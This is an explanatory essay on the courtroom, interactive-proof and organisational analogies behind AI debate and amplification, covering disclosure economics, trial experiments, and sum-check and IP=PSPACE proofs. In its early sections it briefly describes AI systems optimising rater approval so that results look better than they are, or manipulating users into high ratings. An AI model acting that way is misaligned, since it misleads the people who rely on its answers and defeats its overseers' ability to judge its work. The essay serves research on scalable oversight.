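# Courtroom, interactive-proof and bureaucracy analogies behind AI debate and amplification

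## Why researchers looked to courts, proofs and organisations

Debate and amplification are two proposed methods for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions that the human supervisors cannot answer themselves. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. Debate draws on the adversarial trial and on interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science that studies how a weak computer can check the claims of a far more powerful one. Amplification draws on organisations, in which many people each do part of a job that none of them could do alone.

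### The judge's predicament

Developers train most conversational AI systems partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the system to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks such as giving advice or summarising a report, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but it depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

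Suppose a baker asks an AI system whether an eighty-page lease for her shop is safe to sign, and it says yes and gives reasons. She can see that the reasons are clear and that the clauses they cite exist, but not that a definition on page 6 changes the meaning of a repair clause on page 61, so that she would have to pay for a new roof. If thousands of people in her position rate such answers, their ratings will favour clear prose and a confident tone, and training on those ratings will produce more of both. Legal accuracy will improve only as far as the raters can detect errors, and this one comes to light when the roof leaks, long after the training has ended.

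*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the paper that set out amplification, divides tasks by the kind of training signal available for them. A computer program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car drives well, but neither can judge economic policy or the security of a large computer network. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can neither perform them nor take in enough information to judge how well a machine does. Developers could in principle wait for the outcome, but a city comparing two designs for a public transit system would wait about ten years for each new piece of data. Developers therefore tend to train on a substitute they can measure at once, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that pursues the substitute hard enough may make results look better than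 they are, or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The problem is worst when people err in a consistent direction, because random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training for approval on such tasks removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. Human science has a similar weakness. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiment and new theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues worry about judgements that are not corrected in time, above all the judgement that a powerful AI system is safe to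 release.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. Two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) show how the emphasis has changed. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The concern thus widened from a shortage of human time to include a shortage of ability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers both, describing human supervision as hard to scale when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or works outside the reviewer's expertise. Hiring more reviewers helps with the shortage of time, but reviewers who lack the same expertise would make the same mistakes.

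Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his group's research, said the aim was a method whose answers people can trust, even if it leaves many questions unanswered. His example was a language model that proposes drug molecules for a new disease. If the model is unreliable and nobody knows why it chose those molecules, the proposals are almost useless, however much chemistry the model has learned.

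### Two proposals and their sources

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and each system earns its reward by winning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. One could train a system to point out flaws, but its criticism may itself be mistaken, so there must be a chance to reply, and then to reply to the reply, until the dispute comes down to a point that the judge can settle. In the baker's case, one system defends the lease and its opponent shows her the definition on page 6 beside the clause on page 61, so she reads two passages instead of eighty pages. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the judge in a debate assesses the arguments and leaves the underlying task to the debaters.

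In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of an AI assistant answer them, and the person combines the results into a full answer. For the lease, one copy might list every cost that the landlord can pass on, another the ways to end the lease early, and another the places where each defined term reappears. The developer then trains the assistant to answer the original question directly, matching the result of this slower process, a step that researchers call distillation. The improved assistant helps the person in the next round. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person answers a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document while looking only at small parts of the text.

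A trial, an interactive proof and an organisation all involve someone who must decide on the word of others who know more.

| Source | Who knows more | Who decides | What keeps the knowledgeable party honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial trial | The parties, their advocates and the experts they call | A judge or jury with no first-hand knowledge of the case | An opponent who gains by exposing a false claim |
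| Interactive proof | A prover with unlimited computing power | A verifier that can do only modest computations | Checks that a false claim will probably fail |
| Organisation | The staff taken together, each on a small part of the work | The person at the top, who reads their reports | Supervision and incentives |

Bowman gave a reason for caring about the last column when an audience member asked why he did not copy peer review, in which authors argue for what they believe. He replied that many human practices work well because people can be confident that someone who argues for a claim believes it. He did not want to assume this of language models, whose motivations may be alien to us. That made his approach more like a criminal trial, "where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect", as he put it.

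The analogy with human organisations is imperfect. Firms and ministries struggle with incentives and internal politics, but Christiano and colleagues expected amplification to avoid these difficulties because developers train every copy solely to solve the problem it is given. Studying human organisations cannot show whether training actually gives AI systems that single aim.

### Analogy as a suggestion and as evidence

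An analogy of this kind can give researchers an idea for a design, or they may treat it as evidence that the design will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* calls these the heuristic and justificatory roles of analogy, and its examples show how much the strength of the evidence can vary. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Benjamin Franklin had weaker evidence in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and noted that pointed metal attracted the fluid. He thought it probable that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to test this.

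Nyrup's *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei* examines analogies as reasons for pursuing a theory, using the example of physicists who modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. An earlier version of the argument, *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, argues that analogies help by transferring a well-understood way of modelling to a new subject. On this account, an analogy can justify years of work on a theory without making the theory more likely to be true.

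Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, makes a related distinction between analogies that guide a sustained research programme and those that support an individual argument. A programme may succeed even if its analogy turns out to be wrong. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as similar to tuning forks, and searched the spectra of light for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Their search led to discoveries, but quantum theory later explained the spectra in an entirely different way.

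Judging how much support an analogy gives requires looking at its parts. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, did this in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. In her simplest example, which Bartha reproduces, someone compares the Moon with the Earth and wonders whether the Moon has humans too. Hesse calls the known similarities, such as both bodies being spherical, the positive analogy. The known differences, such as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere, make up the negative analogy. The observer does not yet know whether the Moon has humans, as the Earth does, so that property belongs to the neutral analogy.

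Experiments are one way to sort the neutral features of an analogy into positive and negative ones. Ideally, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models*, inquiry sorts all of them. The entry's example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which succeeded with hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron. Similarly, an oversight method that passes a test on simpler questions may still fail on the harder ones it is meant for.

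Hesse required a causal connection between the shared features and the feature being inferred, however many similarities there were. She also ruled out any analogy in which the new case lacks an essential feature of the source, as the Moon lacks air. The philosopher John Norton is more sceptical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that no general rule of analogy warrants any inference and that only particular facts about the new case can do so. *The Technology of Analogical Models* (2022), a study of the economist Irving Fisher's models of money, criticises Hesse's account on another point, calling for more attention to the negative analogy.

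### The premise behind each analogy

Interactive proofs supply the premise that a weak checker can verify strong claims, which is a mathematical result in its own domain. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm and proved that debate between perfect players could then settle questions far beyond what the algorithm could solve alone. But they wrote that the arguments from complexity theory "are analogies only". A human judge may misread a small step or favour a conclusion she already held. It is not yet known whether people, or the language models that stand in for them, check small steps reliably enough for the theorem to apply to them, so this question belongs to what Hesse calls the neutral analogy. The proof analogy is also a clear case of the transfer that Nyrup describes, since researchers could adopt exact definitions and methods of proof as well as the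 general idea.

Researchers took from organisations the premise that many limited workers can together do what none can do alone. Amplification relies on the assumption that a person who coordinates several copies of an assistant gets better answers than a single copy gives. As evidence, Christiano and colleagues (2018) observe that human organisations often significantly outperform individuals. The differences they list between the two cases all make the task easier for machines than for people. The collaboration need not be efficient, because if ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, the assistant still has something to learn from them. The copies also have no conflicting preferences, and they can work one after another, which suits tasks that are hard to carry out in parallel.

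Other differences count against amplification. People in a firm talk to one another and learn how the whole business works, whereas an assistant with one subquestion may see only a few pages. The danger in the baker's lease came from how page 6 related to page 61, and a careless division of the work would send those pages to separate copies. Copies of one model may also make the same errors, and if they do, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight protocols can handle this, because none has a good method for combining evidence with correlated errors. By Hesse's causal condition, the success of firms supports amplification only if whatever makes firms succeed is still present after all these changes.

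The courtroom premise is that opposed advocates expose falsehood. The debate proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical matter. They cite legal argument as a useful analogy because experts in court explain technical matters to judges and juries who know nothing of the field. They also note that a lawyer argues for the client, whatever the truth may be, while a debater in their game may choose its answer, even the same answer as its opponent. In the version that Bowman described five years later, the experimenters instead assign each debater a side, which brings debate closer to the courtroom and gives one of the debaters a reason to mislead.

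Bowman's version relies on both the courtroom and the proof premises, a combination he called a little redundant. The judge is supposed to withhold a verdict until one side has given fully satisfactory reasons, much as a verifier would, while an opponent attacks every claim. Bowman wanted both safeguards because a judge who only checked a single system's argument would need to reason almost infallibly. How much the opponent adds depends on whether adversarial argument helps a listener find the truth. Theorems about idealised verifiers are not much help with that question, so the evidence has to come from what lawyers and psychologists have learned about trials.

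## What was known about adversarial trials as a way to find the truth

In an adversarial trial, the opposing parties gather the evidence and question the witnesses, while a judge or jury listens and then decides. English-speaking countries mostly use this procedure. Most of continental Europe uses an inquisitorial procedure, in which a state agency gathers most of the evidence and the judge does most of the questioning.

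In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), Damaska compared how inquisitorial and adversarial trials treat witnesses. In an inquisitorial trial, no witness belongs to the prosecution or the defence. The judge, who has read a file summarising what each witness knows, lets the witness tell the story freely and then asks questions. The parties may add their own questions at the end. A lawyer who coached a witness beforehand would come close to committing a crime, whereas in an adversarial trial such preparation is normal. There, each side calls its own witnesses and draws out what helps its case, and then the opponent cross-examines them. The judge may also ask questions, but usually knows too little about the case to ask many useful ones.

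Both arrangements can mislead the person who decides. A judge who has studied the file starts with a theory of the case and may more readily believe testimony that fits it. A judge who hasn't read the file can keep an open mind for longer, but hears two partial accounts, and a fact that neither side wants to mention may never come up. Damaska thought it treacherous to say from the psychological evidence alone which procedure is better at finding the truth.

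Real courts also differ less than these descriptions suggest. Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review* (1977), pointed out that a defence lawyer opposes a prosecutor in European criminal courts too, and that lawyers propose most of the evidence in both systems. They thought the main difference was who asks the questions.

### Why two partisans can inform a judge

Economists asked when self-interested parties will reveal what they know. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model the information is verifiable, meaning a party can prove a fact or withhold it but cannot make one up.

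Suppose the baker with the leaking roof hires a roofer, the new roof leaks too, and she sues him. The judge starts from £6,000, the cost of stopping the leak, and should adjust that sum based on four documents. Both parties have copies of all four.

| Document | Effect on the correct award |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a missing seal around the chimney | £4,000 more |
| Invoice for thinner roofing felt than the contract required | £2,000 more |
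| Record of an exceptional storm | £3,000 less |
| Email in which the baker refused a recommended drain | £1,000 less |

The correct award is £8,000. The judge is naive, in that she gives each document its proper weight but never considers what she has not seen. If only the baker appears, the baker shows the first two documents and receives £12,000. If only the roofer appears, he shows the other two and pays £2,000. When both appear, the judge sees all four documents and awards £8,000. Whenever the award is wrong, one party has a document that would correct it and would gain from showing it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the general condition for this result, which is that whatever the facts turn out to be, some party must want them known.

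A shrewder judge could manage without the baker. If she knew which documents a roofer would normally have, and that he wanted to pay as little as possible, she could assume that anything missing counted against him. The roofer would then do better to produce every document except the most damaging, and the judge could infer that one from its absence. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed. An opponent matters most to a judge who cannot reason this way, but even then competition is not generally enough, because the parties' interests must also be sufficiently opposed.

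In this example the parties already have the documents, but in most disputes somebody has to look for them. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers whether to give that job to one investigator or to two advocates, when their pay can depend only on the decision. Suppose a single investigator finds equally strong evidence for the baker and the roofer. The evidence cancels out, so the judge makes the same award as she would if the investigator had done nothing. Paying the investigator for that outcome therefore rewards doing no work, while paying for a clear win by either party gives the investigator a reason to hide the evidence for the other. Two advocates avoid this problem because each earns more by finding evidence for one side.

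Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found a different advantage, which remains even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. It comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses when nobody proves anything. In a simplified case, the only issue is whether the roofer used the right felt, and both answers are equally likely at first. If he did use it, he can prove it nine times in ten, because he keeps his invoices. If he did not, the baker can prove that only three times in ten. The judge announces that the roofer will lose unless he produces proof. She then makes a mistake only when he used the right felt and lost the invoice, which happens in 5 per cent of all cases.

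If a neutral investigator replaced the parties and found proof six times in ten, the average of their two rates, the investigator would have to guess in the other 40 per cent of cases. Half of those guesses would be wrong, giving an error rate of 20 per cent. The judge does better because she can infer a good deal from the roofer's silence, while an investigator's failure to find proof reveals little about who is right. In this simplified case the whole gain depends on the difference between the parties' rates. If each could prove a true claim six times in ten, the judge would learn nothing from silence and the two procedures would produce equally many mistakes. In Shin's own, richer model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better. The theory also predicts that the two procedures will respond differently when the decisive facts stay hidden. Block and Parker (2000) set out to test this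 in the laboratory in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*.

Other models are less favourable to advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weighed the parties' better information against the investigator's neutrality. In their model, the adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence each party can produce, while the inquisitorial court averages a sample. They found that neither procedure is always better.

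### When the assumptions fail

The judge reached the right award in the baker's case because nobody could forge a document. If the baker can invent an inspection report that supports another £3,000, the naive judge awards her £11,000, and the roofer has no further evidence to show. Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, modelled parties who can misrepresent the evidence at a cost. In their equilibrium, at most one party testifies. A party does so when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. Whether the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure is better then depends on the circumstances.

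Evidence can also change without forgery. Damaska described how a witness who prepares with a lawyer may unconsciously fill gaps in memory with whatever suits the lawyer's case, and later mistake the additions for real memories. Expert opinion is open to a similar influence. In an experiment reported in UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed how likely sexually violent offenders were to reoffend. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to find a higher risk than those who believed they were working for the defence. A photograph doesn't change depending on which side pays for it, so the disclosure models fit documents better than testimony.

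Equal access to the evidence is another condition that courts often fail to meet. Suppose the storm record exists only in a meteorologist's archive and the roofer cannot afford the search. The award is again £11,000, although nobody has lied. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they concluded that the inquisitorial procedure may be better because the state controls spending on investigation, which depends mainly on personal wealth under the adversarial procedure.

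Even when both sides can afford to produce evidence, one may reveal less because the other reveals more. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) showed that this can happen when disclosing verifiable facts is costly, and that adding an informed party can then leave the decision-maker worse off.

Both parties may also want to hide the same fact. If the baker and the roofer had agreed to skip a building permit, and an inspection would have caught the missing seal, the permit would matter to the award, but both might keep quiet about it for fear of a fine. An inquisitorial court must investigate all the relevant facts within the charge, and Damaska noted that it does not let the parties agree to leave any out.

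The last assumption was that the judge, though naive about missing documents, correctly weighed the ones she saw. If she cannot make sense of wind speeds and ignores the storm record, she awards £11,000 again. Disclosure cannot correct this error, because she already has every document. The roofer can call an expert to explain the record, but the baker can call another to dispute the explanation, and the judge must then choose between two experts in a subject she does not understand.

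### What laboratory trials found

Psychologists have tested parts of this theory, including how people judge a dispute when they hear only one side. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave 137 students short summaries of six legal disputes. Some students read both sides' arguments and voted, while others read one side's arguments or only the background. All the students estimated how many of 20 voters had favoured the plaintiff. The average estimate was 12.3 among students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's, and 11.3 among those who had read both.

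The one-sided readers knew that the voters had seen more than they had, and they could easily have predicted the missing arguments from the background. They were still more confident than the students who had read both sides, and generally less accurate. In this they resembled the naive judge, which supports the case for letting an opponent speak. However, asking people to rate the strength of the absent side greatly reduced the bias, so a simpler remedy than a second advocate may bring some of the same benefit. Accuracy here meant predicting other students' votes, not discovering who was right.

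The best-known comparisons of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures come from John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, who worked with Allan Lind and others at the University of North Carolina in the 1970s. In a 1972 experiment, they asked students whether a man who had responded violently to an assault in a tavern brawl had acted lawfully. Half of the students first read similar cases in which most defendants had broken the law, so that they would expect guilt. All of the students then heard 25 facts that favoured the defendant and 25 against him. In the adversarial version, two people presented the opposing sets, and in the inquisitorial version, one person presented both.

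The procedure made no significant difference to the verdicts of students with no prior expectation, but more of those who expected guilt voted to convict when a single person presented the facts. Diamond and Zeisel suggested that listeners discount what a partisan tells them but are less skeptical of a speaker who seems balanced.

Damaska accepted the results but doubted that they had much to do with finding the truth. The students heard no witnesses and had no reason to question any of the 50 facts, so he thought the experiment was closer to a comparison of closing speeches. The experiment also had no correct verdict, so there was no way to tell whether the students who resisted their bias were right.

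*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) described a second experiment, on the search for evidence. In it, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a similar case, in which a man named Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass. The students bought facts with points, at a rising price, and chose which ones to pass on to the judge. The researchers told half of them to advance a client's interests, and part of their pay depended on the verdict. They told the rest to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". The researchers also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

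In this experiment, partisans investigated more thoroughly, as defenders of the adversarial system had claimed, but only when most of the facts were against them. With 25 per cent of the facts in their favour, client-centred students bought about 26 facts on average, and court-centred students about 20. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the two groups did not reliably differ. Client-centred students passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while court-centred students passed on roughly the mix they had found.

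Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what evidence would reach the judge. Two court-centred lawyers who had found evidence split 25 to 75 presented it in about that proportion. Two opposed advocates presented it as about 36 to 64, which made the weaker case look stronger than it was in the evidence they had found. The adversarial pairs did not present more facts in total. Multiplying the shares by the average number of different facts gives about 12 facts for the stronger side from the opposed advocates and about 15 from the court-centred pairs. An advocate who was comfortably ahead had little reason to keep buying facts, and the opponent had no reason to supply facts that helped the stronger side.

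This shift helps a judge if the lawyers happened to find mostly one side's evidence first, because the losing advocate's harder search corrects the accident. But if the evidence really favours one side by three to one, the judge sees a closer case than the true one, a drawback that Lind and colleagues acknowledged. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would behave like the students, who had only one case to win or lose. A public defender with a heavy caseload might instead settle the weak case and spend the time on one with better prospects.

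Unexpectedly, advocates in the experiment who faced another advocate passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own client than those who faced a court-centred lawyer. Lind and colleagues thought that strong motivation might have led these advocates to mistake unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Diamond and Zeisel suggested instead that a lawyer who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to mention it first.

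The disclosure models assume that each party knows which facts help it, but later research suggests that a biased advocate may be wrong about that. Spamann (2024) found that law students became biased towards their assigned side after 40 minutes or less with a case, and that a simple intervention did not remove the bias. According to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, playing an adversarial role distorts both how people interpret evidence and what they believe about the case.

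### Other aims of a trial

Courts have purposes besides accuracy, and some of those purposes require accepting more mistakes. Imagine 100 defendants, of whom 80 are guilty. One court convicts none of the innocent but acquits 24 of the guilty. Another convicts three innocent people and acquits only six of the guilty. The first court makes 24 errors and the second makes nine, yet many people would rather live under the first. Damaska insisted on this distinction in his comments on the 1972 experiment, arguing that a procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt may reduce false convictions without reaching the truth more often.

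A procedure must also seem fair to the people who go through it. Diamond and Zeisel reported Thibaut and Walker's finding that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure, although two of those countries do not use it. But preference is weak evidence of accuracy. Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system provides depended heavily on how the dispute ended, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not.

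The long survival of adversarial trials is poor evidence that they are good at exposing falsehood, because a society could also reasonably choose between adversarial and inquisitorial systems for their effects on cost and deterrence. In an experiment by Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022), the inquisitorial system led to less spending on litigation and tended to deter harm more, but fewer cases settled before trial.

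Some legal scholars think the American adversarial system does badly even on accuracy. In *Lessons From Inquisitorialism*, Slobogin argues that it is a significant cause of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. He proposes giving judges more control and ending the parties' control over expert witnesses. Counting errors in court records can't settle the dispute because, as Damaska observed, there is seldom any independent way to establish what happened.

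## How a weak verifier can check a powerful prover, 1981–1992

Computer scientists can avoid the difficulty Damaska saw in courts because the questions they study have definite answers. They can prove how often a method of checking claims reaches a wrong verdict, even against a party that lies as skilfully as possible. The results behind AI debate come from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

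### Solving, checking and playing

Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), told the history of these results as a story about King Arthur, who is sensible but impatient, and Merlin, a magician of unlimited intelligence whom nobody trusts. Arthur's 150 knights fight at dinner, and he has a list of which pairs will sit peacefully side by side. He orders Merlin to find a seating plan for the Round Table that seats only those pairs next to each other.

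If such a plan exists, Merlin can write it down and Arthur can check it by looking at 150 pairs of neighbours. Finding the plan may be much harder, since the number of possible seatings has more than 250 digits. The classes P and NP describe this difference. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. NP contains the problems whose written solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and most computer scientists believe NP also contains harder problems.

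When no peaceful seating existed, Merlin had no plan to show Arthur. Some problems do have a short proof that the answer is no. When Arthur wanted to marry all his knights to ladies they liked, Merlin proved it impossible by showing him 79 knights who between them liked only 78 ladies. But nobody had found an equally short proof that a peaceful seating was impossible, and Arthur imprisoned Merlin in a cave.

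PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both P and NP. For example, suppose two players take turns choosing left or right, and after 100 moves a fixed rule declares the winner. A written strategy proving that the first player can always win would have to cover every possible sequence of the opponent's 50 choices. There are about a thousand trillion of these, too many for Arthur to read. A computer could still find the answer with very little memory by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for the next.

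### A move such that for every reply

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), made the connection between games and memory exact. They defined a machine whose computation can branch in two ways. The machine accepts at an existential branch if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch only if all of them do. By alternating between the two, it can answer questions of the form "is there a move such that for every reply there is a move that wins?" They proved that such a machine, limited to a polynomial number of steps, can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

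One part of the proof relies on searching the game one line of play at a time. The other part shows how a short game can settle a question about an extremely long computation. A computer with little memory can run for an exponential number of steps. Suppose a claimant says that a computation of 1,048,576 steps ends in the answer yes, and a challenger disagrees. The claimant writes down the complete state of the computer at the halfway point. The challenger chooses which half to dispute, and the claimant then writes down the state in the middle of that half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 20 rounds a single step remains, and a judge can check it against the computer's rules.

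A truthful claimant can always give the real states, so whichever half the challenger picks will be correct. If the claim is false, no halfway state can make both halves correct, so the challenger can keep choosing a false half until the claimant has to defend a single false step. Chandra and colleagues described branches of a machine rather than two players, but they pointed out that their results apply to deciding who has a winning strategy in a game.

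### Proofs that involve questions

In these games the judge relies on a challenger who knows where the error is. In 1985, computer scientists began to study what a judge could do without a challenger, by questioning the prover. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, distinguished proofs that can be "written down in a book" from those that can be "explained in class". A lecturer only has to answer the questions students ask, while a writer has to anticipate every question a reader might have.

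They defined an interactive proof as an exchange between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that must work in polynomial time but can toss coins. The exchange must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small probability, whatever strategy it uses.

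In Babai's formulation, the verifier must accept a true statement with probability at least two-thirds and a false one with probability at most one-third. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, only its own coin flips, and it can make the chance of error as small as it likes by repeating the exchange and taking the majority result.

An example from Goldwasser and colleagues uses modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Modulo 7, 5 × 5 = 25 becomes 4, and the squares of the numbers from 1 to 6 are all 1, 2 or 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier secretly picks a number, say 5, squares it to get 4, and tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the verifier sends 4. If it lands tails, the verifier multiplies 4 by 3 to get 12 and sends the remainder, 5. The prover must say how the coin landed, and it always can, because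 4 is a square and 5 is not.

Now suppose the prover makes the same claim about 2, which is a square. The verifier sends 4 on heads and 1 on tails, and since both are squares, the prover can only guess how the coin landed. The false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds. The verifier could easily have listed the squares modulo 7, but no efficient method was known for telling squares from non-squares modulo a number hundreds of digits long whose factors are secret.

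Babai independently proposed a similar system in 1985, in which the prover, Merlin, sees all the coin tosses of the verifier, Arthur. Goldwasser and Sipser soon proved that hiding the tosses does not let a prover prove more statements. But the verifier must be the one to toss the coins, as Babai and Moran (1988) stressed.

### How random questions catch a false total

For several years interactive proofs seemed only slightly more powerful than written ones. Babai thought it plausible that Merlin could never prove that a seating plan did not exist. On 13 December 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced by email a technique that made such proofs possible. They later published it as *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. A version of it, now known as the sum-check protocol, lets a verifier check the number of solutions to a logical formula without counting them, including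 when there are none.

The polynomial x + y − xy represents the formula "x or y", where each variable is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding its values over the four combinations of x and y gives 3, the number of solutions. Longer formulas can be translated the same way, because "not x" becomes 1 − x and "x and y" becomes xy. But a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to add one by one.

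Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101, and inputs to the polynomial can be any whole number from 0 to 100, not just the original 0 and 1.

The verifier first asks for the polynomial in x obtained by adding the cases y = 0 and y = 1. The true answer is x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so sending it would contradict the claimed total. The prover sends 2x + 1 instead. Its values are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, so the verifier finds nothing wrong yet.

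The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100 and gets 37. At x = 37 the prover's polynomial equals 75, while the true one equals 38. The prover must now defend 75, a new false total, and the verifier asks for the polynomial in y when x is 37. The true polynomial is 37 − 36y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 38. The prover needs them to add up to 75, so it sends 37 + y.

The verifier draws a second random number, 12, for which the prover's polynomial gives 49. The verifier now has a number for each variable, so it can evaluate the original polynomial itself and gets 37 + 12 − 37 × 12 = −395, which is 9 modulo 101. Since 49 is not 9, it rejects the claim.

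The prover could have escaped detection only by luck. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and 2x + 1 agrees with x + 1 only at x = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0, the false polynomial would have given the true value, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. In each of the two rounds, at most one of the 101 numbers allows this, so a false total passes with a probability of at most 2 in 101, while an honest prover always passes. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the general bound as the number of variables times the degree of the polynomial, divided by the number of values the verifier draws from. Here that gives a looser limit of 4 in 101, because the term xy has degree 2.

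With a larger modulus, a false total is very unlikely to pass by luck. For 100 variables, a polynomial of degree 300 and about a trillion values to draw from, the chance is at most 3 in 100 million. The verifier reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates the formula's polynomial once, instead of adding 10³⁰ values.

The prover must also send its polynomial before it learns which number the verifier will pick. If it had known that 37 was coming, it could have sent 84x + 61. Modulo 101, the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as the false claim requires, but at x = 37 it gives the true value, 38. The prover could then have answered truthfully for the rest of the exchange, and the verifier would have accepted the false claim.

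### IP = PSPACE

Thirteen days after the announcement, Adi Shamir emailed the result that he later published in *IP = PSPACE* (1992). IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and Shamir proved that it contains every problem in PSPACE. Earlier work had implied that IP contains nothing else. A prover can therefore convince a polynomial-time verifier of who wins the 100-move game, even though the full winning strategy would be far too long to read.

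To adapt the sum-check method to games, Shamir translated "there is a move" into a sum and "for every reply" into a product. If any move works, the sum is positive, whereas a single reply that defeats the player makes the product zero. But each product can double the degree of the polynomials, so after 50 replies the prover might have to send a polynomial with a thousand trillion terms. According to Babai, Shamir solved this by renaming the variables often enough that none passes through more than two products. The degree then stays roughly proportional to the length of the formula.

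### One prover or two

PSPACE thus describes what a judge can learn either from a prover and a clever opponent or by putting random questions to a prover alone. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, find it surprising that a randomised questioner can match a clever one.

Shamir's proof translates a computation into polynomials. Random questions work there because a false polynomial differs from the true one at almost every number, so a single random test will probably reveal the error. In the original computation, one false step may sit among a million correct ones, and a random check would nearly always miss it. A competing prover can lead the judge to that step in 20 rounds. An opponent is therefore more useful for claims that nobody can translate into polynomials, such as the claim that a lease is safe to sign. The 2018 debate proposal based its PSPACE theorem on the arrangement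 with competing provers.

Having an opponent also makes soundness depend on that opponent's ability, because a judge who relies on two provers will catch a lie only if the opponent can find the flaw. A verifier who faces a single prover can catch a lie without help from anyone honest, however much cleverer the liar is.

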